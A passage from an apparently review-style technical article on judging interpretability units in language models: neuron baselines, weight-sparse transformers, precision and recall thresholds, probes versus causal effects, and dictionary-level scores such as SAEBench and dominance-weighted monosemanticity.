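One of the most influential neurons in the agreement task shows how poor the descriptions can be. Neurons in Llama can have positive or negative activations, so each has two descriptions. This neuron's positive description mentions the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"), and its negative one mentions "direct references to objects or concepts". When Arora and colleagues read the examples themselves, they concluded that its activation is negative on plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positive on Spanish and Portuguese verbs meaning "to be able to".

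This neuron has at least two functions, but a test made up of short English sentences covers only one of them. A circuit can therefore be small even if its neurons have many meanings. Arora and colleagues' result shows that neurons are good units for locating the cause of a particular behaviour. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a neuron's firing on arbitrary text is hard to interpret.

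Some features that seemed to improve on neurons may not have done so. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output weights both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of one neuron (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Neuron features reappear when researchers retrain the transcoder, and they account for most of its faithfulness to the original model. The other features vary more between training runs and change less from their random starting weights. For these transcoders, matching a neuron is therefore a good sign, and a feature that matches no neuron might be a real discovery or an accident of that training run.

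### Networks with readable neurons

Another option is to train a network whose own neurons are easy to interpret, which would make a separate decomposition unnecessary. Bricken and colleagues gave up on this because neurons still had several meanings even when only one neuron could fire at a time, but later attempts have done better.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues restricted the connections between neurons. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the network. They trained the models to predict Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in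 an ordinary (dense) model with the same training loss.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In this circuit, one neuron fires on any opening quote, and another activates positively on double quotes and negatively on single quotes. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) ran an automated search on the raw neurons of one of these models and found matching neurons for all 16 categories it tested. These neurons often separated the categories far more strongly than SAE features had.

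Still, when Gao and colleagues checked the quote circuit on all kinds of training text, only some of its parts had exactly one meaning. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results but presents evidence that these compact circuits don't reflect the model's true computations.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, interpreted individual weights without choosing a task. They removed a single weight from a model, recorded where in ordinary text its predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it didn't. The rule passed only if the first restoration undid at least 75% of the damage, the second undid at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than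 half of the text.

In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a short explanation that worked reliably on new text. In a pair of models trained on simple stories, 9.6% did in the sparse one and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no such explanation.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, went back to limiting how many neurons fire. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer and lets only 8 fire on any token. They scored 100 neurons with a detection test:

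| Model | Detection accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Sparse | 0.866 |
| Dense, with the same number of neurons | 0.667 |
| Dense, with about the same training loss | 0.605 |
| Guessing | 0.500 |

The comparison with an equally wide dense model shows that the improvement comes from sparsity and not just from having more neurons. But the test's active texts were weighted towards strong firings, so it could miss second meanings that appear only when a neuron fires weakly. It therefore doesn't refute Bricken and colleagues' argument that sparse neurons can still have several meanings.

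This model is also useful for testing decompositions, because its MLP output is a sum of a few known directions, one for each active neuron. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with as many features as the layer has neurons and the same number active at once. The average cosine similarity between each neuron and its closest feature was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, even though the SAE could in principle have recovered every direction exactly.

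Many of the SAE's features would pass the fourth test because they don't match any neuron, but in this network that mismatch means the features are wrong.

The same researchers also trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. One of them combined neurons for parts of the body, for verbs after "they", and for expressions of time. Although both layers compute nearly the same function, only the sparse layer's neurons were good units. So whether neurons are good units depends on the network, and researchers have to test it for each one.

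Dense models still most need explaining. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Korznikov and colleagues' model is tiny.

### What a fair neuron baseline needs

A fair comparison has to give neurons the same advantages as features. Researchers should read neurons before the MLP's output matrix mixes them, and describe positive and negative activations separately where a neuron has both. If the two are described together, a neuron with one clear meaning in each direction will seem to have no clear meaning. Researchers should also use the best available selection method for each kind of unit, since the choice between integrated gradients and RelP was enough to change Arora and colleagues' result.

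The comparison should also include small groups of neurons, because a single neuron is a weak baseline for a feature that can combine all 512. With Gurnee and colleagues' sparse probing, one could train a classifier to detect Arabic from the best two, five or ten neurons and see how many it needs to match the feature. If five were enough, the SAE would have found a convenient combination of neurons, but nothing that a study of small groups of neurons would miss.

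Finally, the comparison has to account for what the decomposition leaves out. A neuron circuit uses the model's actual activity, whereas an SAE only approximates it. Arora and colleagues included the SAE's error in a circuit as an extra unit if its estimated effect was large enough. This keeps the comparison of circuit sizes fair, but nobody can interpret the error, so an SAE circuit that relies on it is harder to understand than its size suggests.

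## Testing the criteria separately

### The firing threshold

Specificity and sensitivity both depend on how strongly a feature must fire to be counted. Most of the figures so far include every firing above zero. Raising the threshold can only lower sensitivity, and it usually raises specificity, because weak firings are wrong more often than strong ones.

The counts below are invented for the hypothetical Arabic feature from the opening section. In this example, the text contains 1,300 Arabic tokens, and half of the feature's firings are stronger than 5.

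| Count a firing if the strength is | Firings | On Arabic | Specificity | Sensitivity | F1 | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| above 0 | 1,000 | 810 | 81% | 62% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| above 5 | 500 | 490 | 98% | 38% | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Both rows describe the same feature. The higher threshold discards 500 firings, 320 correct and 180 wrong. Losing the 320 correct firings would be acceptable to someone collecting clean examples of Arabic, but not to someone who needs to find all the Arabic in a document.

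The specificity and sensitivity figures have to come from the same threshold. The real Arabic feature has a specificity of 98% only above a strength of 5, so quoting that next to a sensitivity based on every firing would combine two figures that the feature doesn't reach at any single threshold.

A single summary score hides the trade. F1 is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

so it makes no distinction between a false alarm and a miss. Imagine a second feature that fires 1,690 times on the same text, 1,053 of them on Arabic. Its specificity is 62% and its sensitivity is 81%, the reverse of the first row, and its F1 is the same 0.70. But it makes 637 false alarms, and the first feature makes 190.

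Correlation has the same problem. Crall (2023) proves in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* that correlation is close to √(specificity × sensitivity) for a rare concept. Swapping specificity and sensitivity doesn't change this value, so the two features above also have nearly the same correlation.

Choosing a threshold by F1 therefore sets how much false alarms count against misses, which the researcher may not have noticed. In the table, F1 favours the lower threshold, even if the researcher minds false alarms far more than misses. Other summary scores weigh them differently. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares F1 with another score on artificial data with known contents, while letting more and more features be active at once. F1 peaked or fell steadily, because the extra firings lowered precision. The other score, which tolerates extra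 firings, stayed high or rose slightly.

It is better to report specificity and sensitivity together at several thresholds, along with the raw counts and how common the concept is. To compare two features, one can fix the specificity at, say, 95% and see which has the higher sensitivity. The threshold should be chosen on one set of texts and the scores measured on another, since tuning the threshold on the test texts will inflate the scores.

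Part of the trade-off between precision and recall arises when the SAE is trained. Chanin and colleagues found that letting more features be active at once raised recall and lowered precision in a real language model. *SynthSAEBench* reproduces this result with 16,384 artificial features whose true activations are known, so mislabelled text can't fully explain it.

Sensitivity also depends on whether the concept appears alone. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) combines artificial features in pairs and compares the SAE features that fire on each pair with those that fire on its two members separately. With ten artificial features, few unexpected SAE features fired, so precision stayed close to 1, but recall fell because some expected ones did not fire. The mixture may have left them just below the ReLU's cutoff. With 50 or 100 artificial features, recall was generally higher. A test that uses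 only isolated examples could miss this failure.

The researcher applies the threshold only when counting firings, so weak firings still pass into the model's later layers. One could test whether they affect those layers by ablating the feature only on tokens where its strength is below 5.

### Detection without causation

Arad and colleagues' input and output scores suggested that few features both respond to a set of tokens and promote it. Tests on a truth detector show a similar separation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False". They ranked the features of an SAE by how closely each feature's direction aligned with that of a linear probe that detects truth in the model's activity. They also ranked the features by how sensitive the model's preference for "True"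 over "False" was to each feature's strength.

The top 200 features in the two rankings had 22 in common. Tiwari and colleagues ablated equal numbers of features that were on both lists, features that ranked high only for the probe, and random features. Ablating the shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they ablated, compared with about 6% for the probe-only features and 1% for the random ones. But ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's reading more, by a relative 0.24 compared with 0.05 for the shared features.

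The comparison is biased towards the shared features, because one of the two rankings used to choose them measures influence on the answer. When the researchers chose features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%. Ablating the probe-only features also had a much larger effect than ablating random ones, so detection is some guide to causal effect.

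A feature can point in the probe's direction and hardly ever fire, so alignment with the probe is a better guide to a feature's causal effect when combined with how much the feature fires. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's reading on actual inputs, 17.6% of answers flipped, compared with 6.1% when they ablated the 16 features best aligned with the probe.

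### Why observations don't fix the effect

A better statistic can't, in general, close the rest of the gap. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that no statistic computed only from observed activity and outputs generally determines the effect of an intervention. This includes correlations, differences between averages, rank tests and the weights of a probe.

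Let H be the model's activity on a prompt, F(H) the output of interest, and Δ(H) the change that an intervention makes to the activity. Guo and colleagues want to know

α = average over prompts of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

The gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which the output changes as each number in H changes. Multiplying the intervention's change to each number by the matching rate and adding up the products gives the first-order effect, which is close to the real effect if the intervention is small.

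Two prompts, with activity x₁ and x₂, are enough to show the idea of the proof. As long as the activity has at least two dimensions, some unit vector v is at right angles to the line from x₁ to x₂. Suppose a second model's output equals the first model's plus t v · (x − x₁), where x is the activity and t is any number. The extra term is zero at x₁ and x₂, so the two models give the same outputs on both prompts, and every statistic computed from those prompts is the same for both. But if a researcher steers by adding εv to the activity, the second model's output changes by an extra εt. Since t can be any number, the same observations are compatible with a steering effect of any size and either sign.

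Each further prompt removes at most one such direction. The argument works whenever the average change to the activity lies at least partly outside the directions in which the observed activity varies. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts that had the same task, answer and length, so each test group had at most eleven prompts. The activity at each token has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For a typical steering intervention, more than 99.9% of the change's length lay outside the directions covered by the group.

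The theorem has limited force in practice. The second model is a mathematical function, and training might never produce anything like it. Enough varied prompts could also cover every direction, and then the proof would not apply. Anyone with access to the model's weights can also calculate the gradient directly, with one backward pass per prompt.

### Three ways a probe goes wrong

In practice, researchers often fit a line to the output against a feature's strength and read the slope as the feature's effect. Let ρ be the change that this linear probe predicts, which is the slope times the average change the intervention makes. Guo and colleagues split its error exactly into three parts:

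ρ − α = s + c − e

The first part, s, is the Stein residual, the error from using a slope fitted across prompts in place of the output's average local slope. The omitted-variable term, c, arises when other activity rises and falls with the feature but the intervention does not change that activity. The last, e, is the covariance between the size of the change and the output's sensitivity to it. It is zero for steering by a fixed amount but can matter for ablation, where the size of the change depends on how strongly the feature was firing.

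Each of the following examples from the paper has only one nonzero part.

| Source of error | Activity on two equally common inputs, or in general | Output | Intervention | Probe's prediction ρ | First-order effect α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stein residual | x = −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | Two numbers that are always equal | The second number | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
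| Covariance | x = 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The second row shows the most familiar mistake. The first number predicts the output perfectly but has no influence on it. SAE features can easily predict an output without influencing it, because splitting and absorption spread one concept over several features whose activation strengths are related.

The third row also shows a weakness in α. Setting x to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0 on one input and leaves it at 0 on the other. The true average change is −0.5, which matches the probe's prediction exactly. The gradient overestimates the size of this change because the curve flattens as x falls. A first-order estimate therefore also has to be compared with the result of an intervention.

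Guo and colleagues made that comparison on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals, completing analogies and adding numbers. They ablated one feature at a time and recorded whether the correct answer became more or less likely. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe did so in 17% to 35%.

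The probe did worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time, in large part because it used only the last token of the prompt. If a feature was active earlier but not on that token, the probe predicted no change, which counted as a miss. Guo and colleagues also tried probes that averaged over all the tokens. These rarely predicted exactly zero, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the first-order effect in 16% to 54% of cases.

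### The feature ranked 23rd

One of their examples shows how this affects the choice of a feature. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish". An importance score based on observed activity and outputs selected 39 features for this kind of question. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd changed the model's activity by only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403, so this feature had been suppressing "Turkish". The gradient closely predicted both results.

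Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that favoured cases where selection by gradient had done better, so it shows what can happen but is not evidence of how often it does. On the other two prompts in the example, neither ablation changed the probability by more than 0.014.

Guo and colleagues tested the rankings more broadly on 28 combinations of model and task. For each, they steered with all the selected features and checked which ranking had put the most influential one first. With small steps, ranking by gradient did so in all 28 combinations, while ranking by importance score did so in 4, about as many as expected by chance. When they steered by each feature's highest observed strength, the gradient ranking was right in 16 combinations. At five times that strength, it was right in only 5.

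A separate test used some prompts to choose sets of features and others to measure the effect of ablating them. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations. They had larger effects than sets chosen by the importance score in 23, but the uncertainty was too great to rule out an average difference of zero. A large effect may not be the intended one, so these results don't show that the chosen features affected only the intended behaviour.

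Gradients are therefore a good way to shortlist features for small interventions, but testing strong steering requires running the model at the intended strength. Correlations are still useful for finding candidate features.

### Features that never fire

An ablation can also have no effect because the feature was already at zero. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit from July 2026, gives examples from a toy network that compresses 32 known features into eight numbers and represents 22 of them well. For each of the 22, the audit finds the SAE feature with the most similar direction and ablates it on inputs that contain only that known feature.

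In a deliberately weak dictionary, 17 of the 22 ablations had exactly zero effect. These 17 are primarily failures of sensitivity, because the matching SAE feature had not fired on any of the 500 test inputs and the ablation had nothing to remove.

The paper's abstract describes these 17 features as 77% of those that passed a standard test of similarity, but only one of the 17 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, the paper's threshold for a match. When the author retrained the networks with tighter control over randomness, 18 of the 22 features in the weak dictionary met the threshold, and 3 of those 18 never fired. The count of 17 is therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is.

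The better-trained dictionary shows this more clearly. All 22 true features had a match above the threshold, but two of the matches never fired for their true feature, despite similarities of more than 0.999. The toy network had stored certain pairs of true features as opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned one feature for each line. Because an SAE feature's strength can't be negative, that feature fired for only one member of the pair.

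The silent matches could still steer the network. Forcing one of them to a negative strength raised the output for the feature it had failed to detect by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The result shows that the direction affects the network's output, but not that the SAE feature ever has this effect on real inputs, because the SAE never produces a negative strength by itself.

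These results all come from tiny networks, and the retrained results use a single random seed. The audit also includes a small check on GPT-2 with 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a matching feature, and one of those features never fired on its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, but checking whether a feature fires takes only one run of the model and should come before any ablation.

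### A measurement for each failure

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for a model trained on particle physics data. The procedure tests in turn whether a feature is associated with a concept, is selective for it, and has a causal effect on a particular output. It compares each candidate with control features that fire about as often. A feature counts as causal only if its effect is large enough, exceeds the controls' effects and is specific to the concept.

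Testing in this order saves work because most candidates never reach the demanding causal test. But it misses features that influence the output without detecting the concept, such as the silent ones in the toy network. To find every combination of passes and failures, researchers have to run all the tests on at least a random sample of features, including those that fail the first test.

The texts gathered to measure sensitivity can also be used for the causal tests. Ablating and steering the feature on these texts, and recording how strongly it fires each time, would distinguish a feature that fires but doesn't affect the model's output from one that never fired.

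A feature that fails one test can still be useful for tasks that don't depend on the property tested. Bricken and colleagues list several things that a good decomposition would allow, including monitoring a network for a particular feature and changing the network's behaviour predictably. Monitoring depends mainly on specificity and sensitivity, and changing behaviour depends on causal effect.

The table gives one case for each of the main combinations.

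| Passes | Fails | Case | Measurement that exposes the failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity | Sensitivity | Real: a feature for words beginning with S that is silent on "short" | Count its firings on a full list of words beginning with S |
| Automated interpretability score of at least 0.9 | Sensitivity | Real: some features in Tian and colleagues' sample, which fired on at most a fifth of new, similar texts | Generate texts that resemble the feature's examples and see whether it fires |
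| Sensitivity | Specificity | Invented: a feature that fires on all 1,300 Arabic tokens and on 8,700 others | Label a random sample of all its firings, weak ones included |
| Detecting the concept | Causal effect on a given behaviour | Real: a feature that fires on "green" but doesn't affect the answer to a question about the colour of grass | Ablate it during that behaviour, after checking that it fires there |
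| Causal effect when steered | Sensitivity | Real, in a toy network: a feature that is silent on a concept but changes the concept's output at negative strength | Record its strength on inputs that contain the concept |
| Specificity, sensitivity and causal effect | Difference from single neurons | Invented: a feature that copies a neuron devoted to French | Correlate it with every neuron, before the layer's output matrix mixes them |
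| Difference from single neurons | Specificity | Invented: a random mixture of 512 neurons | Label its firings across the whole range of strengths |

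## From single features to a score for the whole dictionary

A dictionary can be made up of good features and still be a bad decomposition. If every feature passed the tests for specificity, sensitivity and causal effect, but all of them concerned writing systems, we would learn almost nothing from the dictionary about what else the layer does. A dictionary can also be redundant, with ten features for Arabic script where one would do. Or it can have thousands of clean features that rarely fire and a handful of muddled ones that supply much of the activity on every token. The average score over all the features would then be high, even though most explanations of what the model did on a given text would depend on the muddled ones.

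### How much the dictionary leaves out

To measure completeness, researchers usually run the model on the same text three times: normally, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the layer's real activity, and with that activity set to zero. If the cross-entropy losses are H, H_SAE and H_zero, then

loss recovered = (H_zero − H_SAE) / (H_zero − H)

The score is 1 if the model predicts text as well from the reconstruction as from the real activity, and 0 if the reconstruction works no better than replacing the activity with zeros. For example, if the loss is 3.00 with the real activity, 3.21 with the reconstruction and 4.00 with zeros, the score is (4.00 − 3.21) / (4.00 − 3.00) = 0.79, or 79%.

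Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for their dictionary of 4,096 features and 94.5% for one of 131,072, but they advised taking both figures with "a significant grain of salt". They worried mainly that a layer probably has a long tail of rare features, each of which reduces the loss only slightly, so the last few percent of the loss could involve more features than all the rest. Their figures are consistent with this, since 32 times as many features still left about a quarter of the original gap. Features that nobody can interpret, or that have several meanings at low strengths, also count fully toward the score. Still, they thought the score measured something real, because removing features like the Arabic one made the model's predictions worse in the expected way.

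They suggested a stricter test that would replace each feature's strength with the strength a language model predicts from the feature's description. The loss would then show how much of the layer the descriptions explain. They estimated that doing this naively for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

The percentage also depends on how much the loss rises when the activations are set to zero, so scores from different places in a network are not comparable. Setting one MLP layer to zero might raise the loss by 0.3, so recovering 79% would leave an extra loss of 0.06. Setting the whole residual stream to zero removes nearly everything the model has computed so far. If that raised the loss by 10, recovering 99% would leave an extra loss of 0.1, which is worse despite the higher score.

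A high score also doesn't show that the decomposition is useful. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time and still give no insight into the model. It could have a separate feature for every possible state of the layer.

### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench therefore gives a dictionary eight scores. Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven types. The table shows which criterion each score relates to.

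| Score | What it measures | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the reconstruction | Completeness |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model predicts where a feature fires from its description | Mostly specificity |
| Sparse probing | How well the best one, two or five features detect a known concept | Specificity and sensitivity together |
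| Absorption | How much of a first-letter signal comes from features other than the letter's own | Sensitivity |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping features changes one attribute of an entity and leaves the others alone | Selective causal effect |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of dangerous biology and leaves other knowledge alone | Selective causal effect |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features removes an unwanted concept from a classifier | Whether a few features hold the whole concept |
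| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one concept's features damages only that concept's classifier | Whether different concepts have different features |

The benchmark includes some comparisons between features and neurons, though none of its scores directly tests whether they differ. Every SAE beat a classifier that used individual numbers from the residual stream, and a set of public SAEs scored higher than MLP neurons on automated interpretability.

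The absorption score also counts the partial and shared absorption that Chanin and colleagues' original measure left out. SAEBench adds up how much each feature contributes in the direction of a first-letter probe. If the main features for the letter S contribute 6 units on a word and other features contribute 4, the absorption score for that word is 0.4. This version works in late layers too, because it doesn't require an effect on the model's spelling.

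To test unlearning, the benchmark picks features that fire often on biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia text, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. It tries several settings and keeps the one that most reduces the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology while keeping accuracy on unrelated subjects above 99%. It counts only questions the model originally answered correctly.

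### Removing a concept from a classifier

SCR and TPP ask whether a small group of features contains all of a concept and little else. Both rely on ablation. SCR works as follows:

1. Collect biographies of male and female professors and nurses. Make a biased set that contains only male professors and female nurses, and a balanced set with all four combinations.
2. Train a linear classifier on the model's activity for the biased set. Gender and profession always go together there, so the classifier learns to use both.
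3. Train a separate probe for gender, and choose the SAE features that contribute most to it. The main results use 20 features.
4. Remove those features' contributions from the activity, and measure how accurately the biased classifier now identifies profession in the balanced set.

The score is

SCR = (A_removed − A_biased) / (A_best − A_biased)

where A_biased is the classifier's accuracy on the balanced set before the removal, A_removed is its accuracy afterwards, and A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone. If these are 60%, 75% and 95%, the score is 15/35, or 0.43. A low score can mean that the 20 features missed some of the gender information, or that removing them also damaged the information about profession.

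TPP doesn't need two concepts that occur together. For a set of classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, the procedure is:

1. Train one probe to recognise each class.
2. For each class, choose the features that contribute most to its probe.
3. Remove one class's features and measure how far the accuracy of all five probes falls. Repeat this for every class.
4. Subtract the average fall in the other classes' probes from the average fall in the probes whose own features were removed.

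If, on average, removing a class's features lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by 25 percentage points and the accuracy of the other classes' probes by 3, the score is 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22.

Neither procedure runs the rest of the language model, so neither shows that the model uses the information in those features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also found that both procedures' scores fail several reliability checks and can drop as the SAE trains.

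### Why one ranking won't do

The eight scores often rank SAEs differently. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved, while absorption got worse and SCR fell for most types of SAE. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting caused the fall in SCR. Most types still did worse when the number of features removed was varied from 5 to 500, so the fall is probably not just because 20 features are a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary.

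Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in nested dictionaries, mostly avoided this decline. In the usual range of sparsity, they were the best type on five of the eight scores. Their reconstructions were slightly worse than those of several other types, so someone choosing an SAE by loss recovered would have rejected them.

Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the scores into one number. The scores differ in scale and noise, and any weighting would be arbitrary unless one knew what the dictionary was for.

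### Five conditions for a dictionary

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, want a dictionary whose features can serve as the basic units of an explanation, so that "this feature contributed to the output" means something to a person. Ideally, features and concepts would match one to one. Four of their five conditions follow from this, and the fifth keeps each explanation short enough to read.

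| Condition | Requirement | How Zhang and Wang measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No redundancy | No two features represent the same concept | Similarity between features' directions |
| Completeness | Every concept has a feature | Reconstruction error |
| Single meaning | No feature represents several concepts | A ranking test called DAME |
| No dead features | Every feature represents some concept | How often each feature fires |
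| Sparsity | Few features are active on any one input | Number of active features |

The conditions depend on the size of the dictionary. If it has fewer features than the layer has concepts, it must omit some concepts or give some features several meanings. If it has more, some features must be dead or redundant. Nobody knows the right number, which depends on how finely one divides concepts.

The measurements are also imperfect. Zhang and Wang counted a feature as dead if it fired on fewer than one token in a thousand, and found average dead rates from 19% to 50% in different collections of SAEs. Yet almost every feature fired at least once in a sample of about 122,000 tokens. Under that threshold, a perfect feature for a concept that occurs once in ten thousand tokens would count as dead.

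The five conditions do not include causal effect. Zhang and Wang say that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on what later layers do with the features.

Zhang and Wang also used the conditions to check what SAEBench measures, by correlating its scores with measures of completeness, single meaning and redundancy across 246 SAEs. RAVEL and TPP should in principle depend on features being distinct and having one meaning, but their rank correlations with loss recovered were 0.97 (for SAEs trained on Gemma only) and 0.77. The researchers' explanation is that an SAE has to capture a concept before anyone can edit it. SAEBench probably strengthens the link by not adding the reconstruction error back after a RAVEL edit, so a poor reconstruction directly damages the model's answers. The number of active features may also raise both scores. In either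 case, a better RAVEL score may largely reflect a better reconstruction.

### Dominance

To judge whether a whole dictionary has features with single meanings, one must combine thousands of scores for individual features. Most evaluations take a plain average. Zhang and Wang object that features differ enormously in how much they are used. They define the dominance of feature i on input x as its share of the total activation:

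ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

If four features are active with strengths of 6, 2, 1 and 1, their dominances are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. A feature's mean dominance is its dominance averaged over all inputs, including those on which it doesn't fire.

Consider an invented dictionary of ten features, scored for interpretability from 0 to 1:

| Feature | Mean dominance | Interpretability | Dominance × interpretability |
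| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One that fires strongly on most text | 55% | 0.30 | 0.165 |
| Nine others, each | 5% | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The plain average is (0.30 + 9 × 0.90) / 10 = 0.84. The dominance-weighted average is 0.165 + 9 × 0.045 = 0.57. Nine of the ten features are interpretable, but more than half of the activation on an average input comes from the feature that scores 0.30.

Real dictionaries are less extreme. Zhang and Wang examined SAEs with about 4,000 to 131,000 features. The ten features that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input, though in some SAEs they supplied over 30%.

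DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation) compares features at different levels of dominance. It takes features that fire on at least 80 texts, sorts them into quarters by mean dominance, and samples 20 features from each quarter. A language model reads the 20 texts on which a feature fires most strongly and describes the feature in one sentence of at most 15 words. The limit is meant to stop a feature with several meanings from scoring well because its description lists them all.

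The language model then receives the description and three other texts, on which the feature's strength is high, medium and low, and ranks the texts by predicted strength. A feature's score is the share of these rankings that are completely correct. Random guessing would score about one in six, or 17%.

### Are the most active features worse?

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs. On average, features in the most dominant quarter scored 61.8%, against 64.1% for the rest, and they scored lower than the rest in 65.2% of SAEs. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small. Giving all the weight to the most dominant quarter would lower the average score only from 63.5% to 61.8%, unless the most dominant features within that quarter were much worse than the others in it.

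The gap also varies with the SAE. Dominant features scored 5.9 points lower than the rest in BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active features, but slightly higher in Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. Zhang and Wang think this may be because their Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had far too many features active. Their results on artificial data support this explanation for JumpReLU, which showed the most consistent deficit in dominant features once they controlled its sparsity. But dominant features also scored 2.7 points higher than the rest in the SAEs they trained on GPT-2 Small.

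Neither firing frequency nor description length explains the gap. It remained at about 2 points when Zhang and Wang compared dominant features with others that fire about equally often, and allowing descriptions of 30 or 60 words didn't close it. The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. On six SAEs, changing which language models wrote and judged the descriptions moved the average gap from 3 points to 19.

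DAME also may not measure whether a feature has a single meaning. Imagine a feature that fires only on Arabic script, with a strength that varies for reasons no one can describe. A judge given the description "Arabic script" could at best identify the low text and guess the order of the other two, for a score of 50%. When Zhang and Wang gave a yes-or-no firing test to the same features in two SAEs, the dominant features did as well as the rest, although the two groups' DAME scores had differed by 9.5 and 11.8 points. They take this as a sign that yes-or-no tests miss the problem, but the dominant features may respond to equally clear concepts and only have strengths that are harder to predict.

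Tests on artificial data with known concepts gave mixed results for dominant features. When a dominant feature fired, one particular concept was slightly less likely to be consistently present than when other features fired, after correcting for how common the concept was. But dominant features had a higher average correlation with their best-matching concept (0.45 against 0.27). Both results can hold because correlation also penalises a feature that covers only part of a concept. How dominant features compare with others therefore depends on whether one measures specificity alone or specificity and sensitivity together.

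The evidence on redundancy is stronger. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. In the median SAE, a feature in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many redundant pairs as the average active feature, and this ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of SAEs. Features with more similar directions also tended to have more similar descriptions, so similar directions are a reasonable sign of similar meaning.

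Redundant features don't always fire together. In one SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample, but only 7 times on the same token. Adding either feature's direction to the model's activity on a set of test prompts raised the score of the word "aim" by a similar amount (0.56 and 0.61). Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, where one direction is divided among features that fire in different contexts. An explanation that mentions only the "the" feature would tie the effect to that context, although the model can produce it in others. But the pair could also be seen as usefully distinguishing two kinds of word, so a count of redundant features based on direction alone may include some a researcher would rather keep separate.

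### Should activation decide the weights?

Weighting by dominance assumes that a feature matters in proportion to its activation. This is roughly true in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, but it need not be true in deeper models. The assumption failed in Guo and colleagues' example about Turkish, where the feature that changed the activity less had the larger effect on the answer. Dominance measures only a feature's share of the SAE's activation, although Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those "contributing most to model computation".

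Weighting by dominance also means that rare features barely affect the score. If a feature for a dangerous topic fires on one token in a million and supplies 20% of the activation there, its mean dominance is 0.00002%. The dictionary's weighted score would be almost the same whether that feature worked perfectly or not at all, even though it is the only feature that matters to someone monitoring the model for that topic.

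Zhang and Wang also report the scores for each quarter separately, which avoids choosing a single set of weights. Another option is to weight each feature by how much the model's loss rises when researchers remove it. Bricken and colleagues raise a similar idea but see significant conceptual problems with it. One such problem is that two features that can substitute for each other might both get almost no weight, however important their function is.

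## Can the scores tell good features from bad ones?

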